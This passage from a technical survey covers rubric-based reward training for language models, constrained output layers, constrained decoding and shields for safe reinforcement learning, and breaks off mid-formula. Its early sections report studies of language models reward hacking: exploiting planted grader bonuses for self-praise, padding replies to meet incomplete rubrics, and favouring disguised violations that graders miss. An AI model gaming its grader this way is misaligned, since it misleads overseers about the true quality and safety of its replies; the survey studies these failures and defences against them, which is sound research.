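To test for reward hacking, Wang and Xiong trained for two passes through the data and measured performance throughout. After step 52, the UltraFeedback win rate declined for two of the three baselines but stayed high for AutoRule and for the baseline tuned to control length. On AlpacaEval, AutoRule finished about five percentage points ahead of all three. Each measurement used only 128 prompts, so the difference at any one point is uncertain. The judged score for every rule also rose during training, but they did not use a stronger judge to check whether the replies really satisfied the rules better, a check that later studies of rubrics made.

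### Graders that accept too much

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt. For a question about a drug, one criterion might be that the reply names the main side effects. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) places rubrics on a scale with constitutions, which are general principles that apply to every prompt. In both cases, a grader's judgments become a reward.

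In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models judged the same replies against the same criteria. Before training, 10.3 per cent of the weak grader's medical judgments wrongly marked a criterion as met, and 6.8 per cent wrongly marked one as unmet. For science, the figures were 19.8 and 4.4 per cent.

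At regular intervals, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected. Under the weak grader, the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent for medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent for science, so most of the apparent late progress was false. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. A weak grader's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its error rate afterwards, because training favours the replies the grader misjudges.

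Most of the mistakes were ordinary. In a third of the cases, the criterion had two parts and the grader accepted a reply that met only one. In others, the grader inferred a claim that the reply never made, or accepted a reply just because it was on the right general topic. Both graders made these mistakes in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Better graders still make many mistakes on hard cases. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 synthesis, reports that 18 judges had balanced accuracies of 56 to 85 per cent on the harder half of disputed rubric items.

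*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that wrongly accepting an answer generally does more damage than wrongly rejecting one. Random rejections mostly slow learning, but consistent ones can do lasting harm. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that a model can learn to refuse questions it could answer correctly because its grader was biased against answers of that kind.

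### Which loopholes a model finds

A flaw in the judge, however severe, affects training only if the model produces a reply that exploits it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes measuring, before training, how often the starting model produces each kind of bad reply and how often the judge accepts it. If one reply in 1,000 contains self-praise and the judge wrongly rewards half of these, training initially reinforces this behavior in about one reply in 2,000. In one case the paper cites, a judge failed fixed tests at high rates but was not exploited, while a more accurate judge derived from it was.

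In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in the scoring by adding 0.5 to a reply's score whenever it showed a chosen feature, such as praising itself, using certain words or following a particular format. They tested four features on each of two tasks, and the model exploited the flaw in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to do so sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good replies than in bad ones, presumably because training then reinforced the feature along with good quality.

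The damage could be larger than the benefit of training. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted flaw raised this to 47.4. Training with a planted flaw, a bonus for self-praise, lowered it to 36.1. In the two settings where no hacking appeared, the model may not have trained for long enough, so a clean run doesn't show that a grader is safe for longer training.

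One mitigation is to make the reward less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion is not always rewarded. All replies to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria at that step, so the comparison between them stays fair. In the paper's largest science run, a stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The training judge still overrated the replies in both cases. Dropout also cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

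### Replies that satisfy an incomplete rubric

Improving the grader does not help if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues used their three reference models as judges to compare replies from before and after training with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they saw the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

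On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. This is probably because 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 9 per cent rewarded it for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. A model can meet more of the first kind of criteria by writing more, and the replies did become longer and include more false claims. The weights clearly create this incentive, but the evidence that it caused the changes in scores is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run.

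This imbalance would be difficult to remove. People can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer can mislead. OpenAI's safety rules were easier to write because they covered a few recognisable behaviours, and the ordinary reward model still scored everything else. Mu and colleagues say that rules would be harder to write for judging something like the quality of an essay.

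### Ideological inference engines

A model can also extend an incomplete list. The ideological inference engine, a proposal that nobody appears to have tested as a whole, does this for statements of human values. People write a seed list, such as a charter, and a language model suggests further statements in the same spirit. A pruning step keeps those that the existing statements support. A verifier then scores behaviour against the enlarged list. For example, it might describe the likely outcome of an action in words and measure how strongly the statements support that description. In training, the score could replace human feedback and serve as a correction to some main objective.

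The proposal addresses the objection that an agent that keeps getting more capable will eventually game any fixed list and fixed verifier. As the agent improves, the engine adds statements to the list that close loopholes and cover new situations. To find weak places, one could remove some statements at random and test, in a contained setting, whether the remaining ones still stop the agent from violating the removed ones. Where they don't, the engine would focus on adding more statements.

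This answers only part of the objection, as the author acknowledges, because the verifier and the method of expansion stay the same. The rubric experiments suggest this is a serious weakness. Adding statements can fill gaps in the list, but a verifier that accepts half-satisfied statements will also accept new ones that are only half satisfied. The seed may also be compatible with many sets of values. The author compares this to enlarging a blurred photograph, where many sharp pictures fit the same blur.

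Pruning could also reject a statement about an important value that the seed omits, because the rest of the list may give that statement little support. TEIRESIAS had a similar limitation when it suggested conditions from existing rules.

Adding rules in response to observed behaviour seems more promising. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a research system that writes new negative rules during training when it detects reward hacking. This closes loopholes the model has actually found, but only after the hacking has started and been detected. Shan and Shao warn that updating rubrics and models together risks feedback loops and a gradual drift in the criteria. If the criteria drift, the reward may keep rising while the standard it measures changes.

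Engineers can also close some loopholes beforehand. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs for the criteria that a program can check and a model for the rest. A program that counts words is much harder to exploit than a model that judges whether an answer is concise, though it doesn't check whether the words are correct.

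### What a reward can bound

Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If training found the exact optimum, the probability of each reply would be its original probability multiplied by e^(R/β), where R is the reply's total reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. This formula determines how much a rule can change the model's behaviour.

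In the car example, the polite refusal scores 2.5 points more than the instructions. With β = 0.5, the instructions become e⁵, or about 148, times less likely relative to the refusal, but their probability stays above zero if the starting model could produce them. The disguised instructions score 0.65 points more than the refusal, so they become e^1.3, or about 3.7, times more likely relative to it. Halving β strengthens the optimisation and raises these factors to about 22,000 and 13, so violations the grader misses become more likely even as those it detects become rarer. Real training only approximates the optimum, so these ratios are not guaranteed.

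An average reward bounds the violations that the grader reports on the prompts it scored. If replies satisfy 98 per cent of 25 equally weighted rules on average, there is half a violation per reply, so a single rule could fail in as many as half of all replies. The average would have to be at least 99.96 per cent to guarantee, on its own, that no rule fails in more than 1 per cent of replies. Recording each rule's score separately gives a much tighter bound without extra grading.

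Estimating the real violation rate from the reported one requires knowing what fraction of violations the grader misses. If it misses half and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 1 per cent means a real rate of 2 per cent. People or a stronger judge must measure the miss rate on the trained model's own replies, because training can raise it. The corrected rate is still an average over prompts like those tested, so a rule that no reply may ever break also needs a separate check on each reply.

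## Output layers that allow only answers consistent with the rules

Because penalties and rewards cannot exclude forbidden answers, engineers add a component that applies the rules to each answer before anything else uses it. The component can give every forbidden answer a probability of zero and rescale the other probabilities, or it can move a forbidden answer to a nearby permitted one. Both methods make each individual prediction obey the rules, but rules about sequences of actions need more, because a permitted action can make a later violation unavoidable.

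### Giving forbidden answers zero probability

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace a network's last layer with one that computes the probability of each complete answer y to an input x as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the probability before the rule applies, c is 1 if the answer satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the total probability of all permitted answers. This is ordinary conditioning, like rescaling the chances of 2, 4 and 6 after learning that a die shows an even number.

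In the driving example, the probabilities are 0.6 for red, 0.1 for pedestrian and 0.4 for stop. If the three are independent, the rule "if red or pedestrian, then stop" changes the probabilities of the eight combinations as follows.

| Red | Pedestrian | Stop | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.216 | 0.351 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.016 | 0.026 |
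| no | no | yes | 0.144 | 0.234 |
| no | no | no | 0.216 | 0.351 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.036 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 0.324 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 0.024 | 0 |

The probabilities of the permitted combinations add up to 0.616, the same number that determines the semantic loss. Stopping never breaks the rule, so "stop" keeps all of its 0.40 and rises to 0.40/0.616 ≈ 0.65. A car that would have driven on now stops. But "red" keeps only the 0.24 that it shares with "stop", so it falls from 0.60 to 0.24/0.616 ≈ 0.39. If the light is red, the car now acts correctly but reports the wrong light.

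The outputs are now consistent with the rule and so with one another. They may still be wrong, because the rule contains no information about this particular light. If the network had given "stop" only 0.1, the same calculation would put "stop" at 0.24 and "red" at 0.14. The car would drive on, possibly through a red light, and its output would still satisfy the rule.

An engineer who trusts the camera more than the driving decision can hold the probabilities of red and pedestrian fixed and let the rule change only the probability of "stop". The probability of "red or pedestrian" stays at 0.64, and the car must stop in those cases, while in the other 0.36 it stops with its original probability. This gives "stop" a probability of 0.78 in the original example and 0.68 in the harder one, so the car stops in both. The formula is the same as before, but someone has to decide which estimates it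 can change.

The guarantee covers a complete answer that the layer selects, but not a set of separately rounded probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues select the most probable complete answer, and in the table two answers tie for first place, one of which is to drive on. Rounding each proposition separately would give "stop" here, but in other cases it can break the rule. For example, if exactly one of three lamps must be on and each has a probability of one third, rounding switches them all off.

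The table assumes that propositions are independent, but the layer doesn't require this. Ahmed and colleagues let q represent dependencies between propositions, so a network can express "stop if and only if red" without being certain about the light. They tested the layer on finding the shortest path through a small grid, predicting how people rank types of sushi, and finding the cheapest path across a map from the game *Warcraft II*. The results table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right, followed by the percentage that satisfied the rules.

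| Task | Ordinary output layer | With semantic loss | With the new layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through a 4×4 grid | 5.6 / 7.0 | 28.5 / 75.2 | 37.6 / 100 |
| Sushi ranking | 1.0 / 2.7 | 15.0 / 69.8 | 20.8 / 100 |
| Path across a 12×12 map | 55.0 / 56.9 | 59.4 / 61.2 | 78.2 / 100 |

The layer improved accuracy on all three tasks. Every sushi ranking it produced was valid, but almost four in five were wrong. On the maps, a wrong path was often nearly as good as the best one, so the exact-match score makes those results look worse than they are.

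### Moving an answer to a permitted one

*CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the network's outputs instead of conditioning on the rule. It accepts any rules in propositional logic and uses them to keep each output within limits set by the others. In the driving example, such a layer can require "stop" to be at least as high as "red" and "pedestrian", so it raises "stop" from 0.4 to 0.6 and leaves "red" unchanged. Giunchiglia and colleagues also adapt the training loss to the layer, so that the network learns with the rules in place. They report better results than ordinary networks and earlier methods on 19 datasets, including one for autonomous driving.

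These corrections often depend on the order in which the layer fixes its outputs. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) processes the outputs in an order that the user chooses and gives each one its most probable value among those still permitted. In the driving model, fixing "red" first gives a red light, and the layer then has to raise "stop" to just above one half. Fixing "stop" first gives a decision to drive, and the layer then has to lower "red" to just below one half. Both answers satisfy the rule, but only the first is safe at a red light, so propositions about the road should come before the decision.

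The disjunctive refinement layer (DRL) does something similar with numbers. Stoian and Giunchiglia designed it in *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) for models that generate tables of artificial data, such as patient records. These models often break even simple rules, such as that a patient's maximum haemoglobin level cannot be below the minimum. No records generated with the layer broke the rules. Without it, more than half of the records did in 13 of 25 tests, and all of them did in five.

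DRL handles linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". In one example from the paper, x₅ must be at least x₁ and at most x₄, and if it is greater than x₂, it must also be at least x₃. If x₁ to x₄ are 2, 4, 7 and 9, x₅ can lie between 2 and 4 or between 7 and 9. DRL moves a generated value that breaks the rules to the nearest permitted value, so 5 becomes 4 and 6 becomes 7.

The layer sets x₁ through x₄ before x₅, so their values must leave at least one valid value for x₅. If x₁ were 2 and x₄ were 1, no value of x₅ would satisfy the rules. Before the model runs, DRL therefore derives the hidden rules that the earlier values must satisfy. In this example, x₁ must be at most x₄, and either x₁ must be at most x₂ or x₃ must be at most x₄.

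### Changing all the values together

Fixing values one at a time can change an answer more than necessary. Suppose b must be at least three times a, and a network predicts a = 4 and b = 6. If DRL fixes a first, it has to raise b to 12, a change of 6, when lowering a to 2 would have required a change of only 2. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) adjusts all the values at once and minimises the total change.

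Rules with "or" are difficult because they create gaps between permitted values. If a number from 0 to 10 must be at most 3 or at least 7, the permitted values form two separate intervals. Linear programming, the standard fast method for such problems, works only on a single region without gaps. Filling the gap would permit the forbidden values between 3 and 7.

DisjunctiveNet adds a second coordinate, the distance from the network's prediction, before filling the gap. For a prediction of 4.5, the nearest value in the lower interval is 3, at a distance of 1.5, and the nearest in the upper interval is 7, at a distance of 2.5. On a graph with distance as height, the filled region slopes up from 3 to 7. Its lowest point is at 3, so the program returns 3. In general, every corner of the filled region belongs to one of the original permitted regions, and a linear program that has a best solution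 always has one at a corner.

However, the solver has to return a corner. If the prediction is 5, then 3 and 7 are equally near, and every point between them on the graph is equally low. A solver that stops halfway between them would return 5, which the rule forbids. Pal and Li state this requirement and name solvers that meet it.

DisjunctiveNet was tested on a simulated cooling system with seven rules, some of which apply only to certain inputs. It satisfied the rules in every test case, including cases unlike the training data, where networks trained with penalties broke them much more often. Its predictions were also considerably closer to the correct control settings. Each prediction took about 29 milliseconds, compared with less than a microsecond for the network alone. That is fast enough for a cooling system but could be too slow for a model that makes thousands of predictions a second.

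On a real task, identifying blood cell types from gene activity, the benefit depended on the amount of training data. The rules required at least one of the associated cell types to receive a high probability if certain genes were active enough. DisjunctiveNet had a better F1 score than the plain network when there were few training examples. With many examples, the plain network had the best score, although it broke the rules much more often. A baseline that chose answers using only the rules satisfied most of them but classified the cells badly.

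### When no permitted answer exists

All these layers guarantee that the complete answer satisfies the formulas for every input, provided that a permitted answer exists and the software finds it. This holds even when the input is unusual or the network is badly trained.

Suppose an engineer adds the rule "if an ambulance is behind, do not stop", and the car meets a red light with an ambulance behind it. If the layer treats the light and the ambulance as given facts, no action satisfies both this rule and the rule to stop at a red light. In the formula from Ahmed and colleagues, Z is then zero, so the division is undefined. If the network estimates the light and the ambulance itself, some answers are permitted, but in each of them either the light is not red or there is no ambulance behind. The layer therefore outputs a false description of the road, with no sign that conflicting rules caused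 the error.

In the blood-cell data, the rules sometimes contradicted each other. When this happens, DisjunctiveNet passes the network's answer through unchanged, and Pal and Li leave the case out of the satisfaction score. Its score of 100 per cent on that task therefore covers only the cases in which the rules could be satisfied. This is a fair way to compare methods, but a car would need a safe default for the remaining cases. Engineers can also use a solver such as Z3 to prove beforehand that every possible input has at least one permitted answer. CASPER's preparatory step reports rules that cannot be satisfied.

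The guarantee also does not determine what the propositions refer to. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy every constraint under several mappings between concepts and labels.

### How rules grow when software rewrites them

Most of these layers first translate the rules into a standard form, which can be far longer than the original. DisjunctiveNet's guarantee requires a list of complete cases, each made up of one alternative from every rule. Seven rules with two alternatives each can give 128 cases, and 30 such rules can give more than a billion. Many cases are impossible and drop out, which kept the cooling problem small. Pal and Li also offer a version that treats each rule separately and grows only in proportion to the number of rules, but it can return forbidden answers.

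Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a list of cases for their map problem would have trillions of entries, so they compile the rule into a circuit instead. The circuit is a network of additions and multiplications in which different cases share their common parts. The layer's running time is proportional to the size of this circuit multiplied by the size of the circuit for q. This works well if the rule's circuit is small, but for some rules it grows exponentially. DRL has a similar problem with its hidden rules, because each value it eliminates can create many new rules.

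CASPER also derives hidden rules in advance. The computation this step requires grows exponentially with the number of earlier outputs that constrain a single later one, directly or through the hidden rules. Long problems are therefore manageable if each output depends on only a few others. Konathala and colleagues applied CASPER to sums of 1,024 handwritten digits, while the semantic probabilistic layer and CCN+ exceeded the time limit at 16.

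On 12×12 maps, CASPER and CCN+ always produced valid paths, and 78.7 per cent of CASPER's paths and 74.2 per cent of CCN+'s were optimal. The semantic probabilistic layer timed out, although Ahmed and colleagues had used it on maps of that size. This may be because Konathala and colleagues allowed five seconds per training example and wrote the path rule as a series of steps that may revisit a square. On 30×30 maps, CASPER was the only method with a guarantee that finished. All of its paths were valid and 12.1 per cent were optimal, while 6.4 per cent of the plain network's paths were valid and 5.1 per cent were optimal.

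Another test removed CASPER after training. On the 12×12 maps, 57.8 per cent of the network's paths were then optimal, against 59.7 per cent for a network that had never used the layer. Adding CASPER only after training gave 78.3 per cent, almost the full benefit. The network apparently learned very little from training with the rules, so the layer has to stay in place.

### Corrected, constrained and unconstrained learners

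*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) introduces NeSySy, a generator of artificial problems for testing when such layers help. NeSySy creates random rules, uses a solver to confirm that they are satisfiable, and produces data in which every correct answer obeys them. For true-or-false outputs, each rule is a clause like those in 3SAT, and more clauses per variable leave fewer permitted answers.

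They compared a plain network with three alternatives. The first was CCN+. The second left the network unchanged and used a solver to replace each forbidden answer with the permitted answer that differed from it in the fewest places. The third was a sequential learner, which predicts the outputs one at a time, using the earlier ones, but receives no rules. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points relative to the plain network.

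| Clauses per variable | Plain network: violations | CCN+: accuracy | Solver correction: accuracy | Sequential learner: accuracy | Sequential learner: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 4.0% | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 0.0% |

Solver correction can't reduce accuracy here, because every correct answer obeys the rules and the solver replaces only answers that break them. At two clauses per variable, it turned somewhat more than a third of the forbidden answers into correct ones. The rest are still wrong but now obey the rules, which makes them harder to notice. No correction that changes only forbidden answers can reduce accuracy, so the apparent drop in accuracy for CCN+ probably comes from how the layer affects training, though the drop is small relative to its uncertainty.

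The rules helped less when there was more training data. Solver correction added 6.1 points with 400 training examples and 1.7 with 16,000. For numerical outputs, solver correction reduced the average error by 3 to 5 per cent. DRL increased the error by about 38 per cent at two clauses per variable and could not finish its preparation for more complex rules. Stoian and Giunchiglia found improvements with DRL, but they measured how useful the generated tables were for training other models, and a record can be useful for that without being close to a particular correct answer.

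NeSySy may favour solver correction, because one of its methods for producing correct answers moves a network's outputs to the nearest permitted ones, as the correction does. The sequential learner also had an advantage that real data may not offer, since none of its examples broke a rule. The learner does not guarantee that its answers follow the rules, and Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest combining it with a solver.

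### Constrained decoding

A language model is also a sequential learner: it generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero at each step and rescales the others. If a reply has to be valid JSON, a common data format, a program tracks which characters can come next and rules out tokens that would break the format.

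The mask must block tokens that leave no permitted way to finish the text, as well as tokens that break the rule immediately. For a format such as JSON, a program can check that each partial text still has a valid completion. Every finished reply then obeys the format, although a reply that hits a length limit may stop before it is valid.

Even a perfect mask can distort the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose a model gives a car a two-word instruction, and near a school the rule permits only "drive slowly" and "stop now". The model starts with "drive" 90 per cent of the time, then continues with "on" 99 per cent of the time and "slowly" 1 per cent. It starts with "stop" the other 10 per cent of the time and always continues with "now". The original probability of "drive slowly" is therefore 0.009, and that of "stop now" is 0.1. Conditioning on the rule gives "stop now" a probability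 of 0.1/0.109, or about 92 per cent. Masking word by word gives it only 10 per cent, because the mask allows both first words and then forces "slowly" after "drive".

Constrained decoding gives it 10 per cent. At the first step, both "drive" and "stop" can lead to a permitted answer, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. At the second step, the mask removes "on", so the model has to write "slowly". "Drive slowly", to which the model had given a very low probability, now appears 90 per cent of the time because the model chose the first word before the rule had any effect. CASPER can make the same kind of mistake when it fixes outputs in order.

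The correct distribution requires multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the rest of the text will satisfy the rule. Here that is 0.9 × 0.01 for "drive" and 0.1 × 1 for "stop", which restores the 92 per cent. For a real language model, calculating this chance requires a sum over an astronomical number of possible continuations. Ctrl-G, which Konathala and colleagues cite as applying the principle of constrained output layers to language, estimates the chance with a smaller model, for which the sum is manageable. Another option is to generate complete answers and discard the forbidden ones. This gives exactly the right distribution but would take about nine attempts per answer in this example, and more if permitted answers are rarer.

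Masking works for rules that a program can check in the text itself, such as a format, a list of permitted commands or an upper limit on a dose. It can't enforce a rule like "contains no judgmental language" in the same way, because checking that rule requires a grader to assess the reply's meaning.

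## Shields that restrict actions over time

A decoding mask has to look ahead because a partial text can satisfy every rule and still have no permitted ending. The same problem arises when a program controls a car or a robot, but the program must also predict how the surroundings will change.

Suppose a car is d cells from the stop line at a red light and is moving at speed v. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, keep it, or lower it by 1, and it then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. If it brakes as hard as possible, it covers another (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 cells, which add up to v(v − 1)/2. It can therefore still stop in time only if

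d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

At d = 4 and v = 2, the car has three options.

| Action | New speed | New distance | Distance needed to stop | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3 | 1 | 3 | block |
| Keep speed | 2 | 2 | 1 | allow |
| Brake | 1 | 3 | 0 | allow |

None of these actions crosses the line, so a check of this step alone would allow all three. But after accelerating, the car has 1 cell left and needs 3 to stop. Even if it brakes immediately, it moves 2 cells and crosses on red. The shield has to block the acceleration, because one step later no action can prevent the violation.

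### Computing a shield as a game

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield from a rule and a model of the environment. They write the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to "and", "or" and "not". The rule for the car is G(red → ¬cross), which means "always, if the light is red, do not cross the line".

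The method handles safety rules, which are rules that, if broken, are always broken within a finite number of steps. An example from the paper is "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". "The car eventually arrives" is not a safety rule, because at any point the car could still arrive later.

Software translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that records as much of the past as the rule requires, such as how long the valve has been open. The model of the environment lists what can happen after each action. It can be coarse and needs no probabilities.

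Together, the automaton and the model define a game. At each step the environment moves first, for example by choosing the colour of the light, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can ensure that it never loses, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it keeps the agent inside this region.

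A simple algorithm finds the winning region by elimination. It starts with every state in which the agent has not yet broken the rule. It then removes each state where some move by the environment leaves the agent with no action that leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. If the light stays red, the first pass removes d = 0, v = 2, because even a braking car moves 1 cell over the line. The second pass removes d = 2, v = 3, because braking there leads to d = 0, v = 2. The states left at the end are exactly those with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

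The model also determines how many harmless actions the shield blocks. Suppose the light is green at d = 4, v = 2. If the light in the model can turn red without warning, the shield blocks acceleration here too, because the car could reach d = 1, v = 3 just as the light changes. If the model always includes at least one step of amber before red, the shield allows acceleration, because the car can then cross on amber.

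The number of states grows quickly. Distances from 0 to 100 and speeds from 0 to 10 give 1,111 combinations, and a second car with its own distance and speed raises this to about 1.2 million. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the game manageable by including only what matters for the rule. The game can leave out the passenger's destination and preferences, even though the learner must consider them.

### What the classical guarantee covers

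The agent never breaks the rule, even early in training, if it starts in the winning region and the model is correct. This holds for any learning algorithm. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check its choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues also require minimum interference, meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation.

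A model is correct here if it is conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can fail for one step, but the model omits this possibility. At d = 4, the shield lets the car keep its speed of 2, which takes it to d = 2. If its first attempt to brake then fails, the car reaches the line still moving at speed 2 and crosses it on the next step. The proof holds only if the brakes always work.

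Adding one possible brake failure to the model increases the required distance to v(v + 1)/2. At d = 4, v = 2, the shield then allows only braking. If the model lets the brakes fail any number of times, a moving car is never certain to stop, so the shield never lets the car start moving. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of classical shields, which block every action that could later lead to a bad state, however small the probability.

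### Rules with deadlines

"The drone recharges within ten minutes" is a safety rule because missing the deadline visibly violates it. "The drone eventually recharges" has no deadline, so it is not a safety rule. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) enforce rules with deadlines during training, even when the charger is on a moving vehicle whose route the drone does not know.

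Their method keeps track of the spare time before the drone has to head for the charger. For a single visit, this is

τ − (D + cτ) / (u − w)

where τ is the time left, D the current distance, c the charger's top speed, u the drone's top speed, and w the strongest disturbance, such as wind. The formula assumes that the charger moves directly away for the whole time and that the wind always blows against the drone. With 10 seconds left, a distance of 30 metres, and speeds of 1, 6 and 1 metres per second for c, u and w, the spare time is 10 − 40/5 = 2 seconds. As it runs out, the method increasingly overrides the learner's steering.

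The guarantee depends on knowing c, u and w. If the wind reaches 3 metres per second, the same trip could take more than 13 seconds. Yüksel and colleagues also assume that the drone can move in any direction immediately, and they tested the method only in simulation.

### Allowing a small risk

When absolute safety is impossible, an engineer can limit the probability of a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses a model checker to assess actions over the next 10 steps. A model checker is a program that calculates how likely a system is to break a rule. The tests used the game PAC-MAN and a simulated warehouse, with models of about a million states.

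This kind of shield compares each action with the safest one available. In the version Heck and colleagues analyse, a setting δ determines how much extra risk is acceptable. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows any action at most twice as risky as the safest, where risk is calculated assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

Such a shield does not limit the total risk. Suppose the limit for a two-stage trip is a 10 per cent risk of a crash. At each stage, the car can take a detour with a 3 per cent risk or a shortcut with a 6 per cent risk. Taking one shortcut gives a total risk of 8.8 per cent, which is within the limit, but taking both gives 11.6 per cent. The shield allows both because neither shortcut has more than twice the risk of the detour. To keep to the limit, the shield would have to record whether the car took the first shortcut.

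Memory solves this problem, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of this kind can both guarantee a probabilistic limit and allow every policy that respects it. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to junction A or B. Each junction has a safe road and a road that always leads to a crash, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 50 per cent. A policy that takes the dangerous road at only one junction meets the limit, but a policy that takes it at both always crashes. When the agent chooses the dangerous road at A, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done at B. It must therefore either allow the dangerous road at both junctions, which permits the policy that always crashes, or block it at one or both, which interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

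The shield must therefore make an assumption about the paths it does not observe. Heck and colleagues tested pessimistic shields, which assume that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible on those paths, and optimistic shields, which assume that it would have behaved as safely as possible. The pessimistic shields allowed the same actions as classical ones, and the optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Heck and colleagues also built shields step by step from records of an agent's choices. These shields keep the guarantee and allow considerably more actions, but they can need very many records.

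### When the probabilities are unknown

A probabilistic shield needs the probability of each outcome, which in practice has to be estimated. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use samples to calculate an interval for each probability, then treat safety as a game in which an opponent chooses the worst probabilities within those intervals.

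The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the overall limit. Whenever it chooses an action, it assigns a budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the expected next budget, under the worst-case probabilities, is no greater than the current one, and if each state's budget is at least the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from there. In the coin-toss example, the agent can assign a budget of 100 per cent to A and zero to B, which averages 50 per cent. It may then take the dangerous road at A but not at B.

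Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove two main results about this shield:

- **Soundness.** Every policy that follows the shield keeps the probability of a violation within the limit. This holds in the real environment if the true probabilities lie within the intervals.
- **Optimality.** For every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the intervals, the shield allows one that earns almost as much reward. The difference disappears if the shield uses the exact lowest risk for each state. The proof requires bounded rewards, a safest policy that stays strictly below the limit, and a simplified view of the environment that still identifies the exact sequence of states.

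The optimality result can hold despite the impossibility proof from Heck and colleagues because the agent here must declare in advance where it will take its risks, information that their shields do not receive. Another theorem bounds the reward lost in the real environment, and this loss shrinks as the estimates improve.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on media streaming, a grid world and Pacman, each in two variants, using 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. They set the overall confidence in the intervals at 95 per cent. The robust shields met the safety limit, and their reward rose with the number of samples. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. In one Pacman variant, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no robust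 shield could satisfy the limit.

Each evaluation used 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. These are too few episodes to measure small risks precisely, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof. The samples came from a simulator that could try every action in every state, including dangerous ones.

Samples alone can't rule out an outcome that has never occurred. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the engineer knows which outcomes are possible, or that every possible outcome has some known minimum probability.

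### How data widens the learner's scope

Suppose the limit on a manoeuvre's risk is 5 per cent, and it has failed in 2 per cent of trials. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for the failure rate. After n independent trials, the true rate differs from the observed one by at most

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

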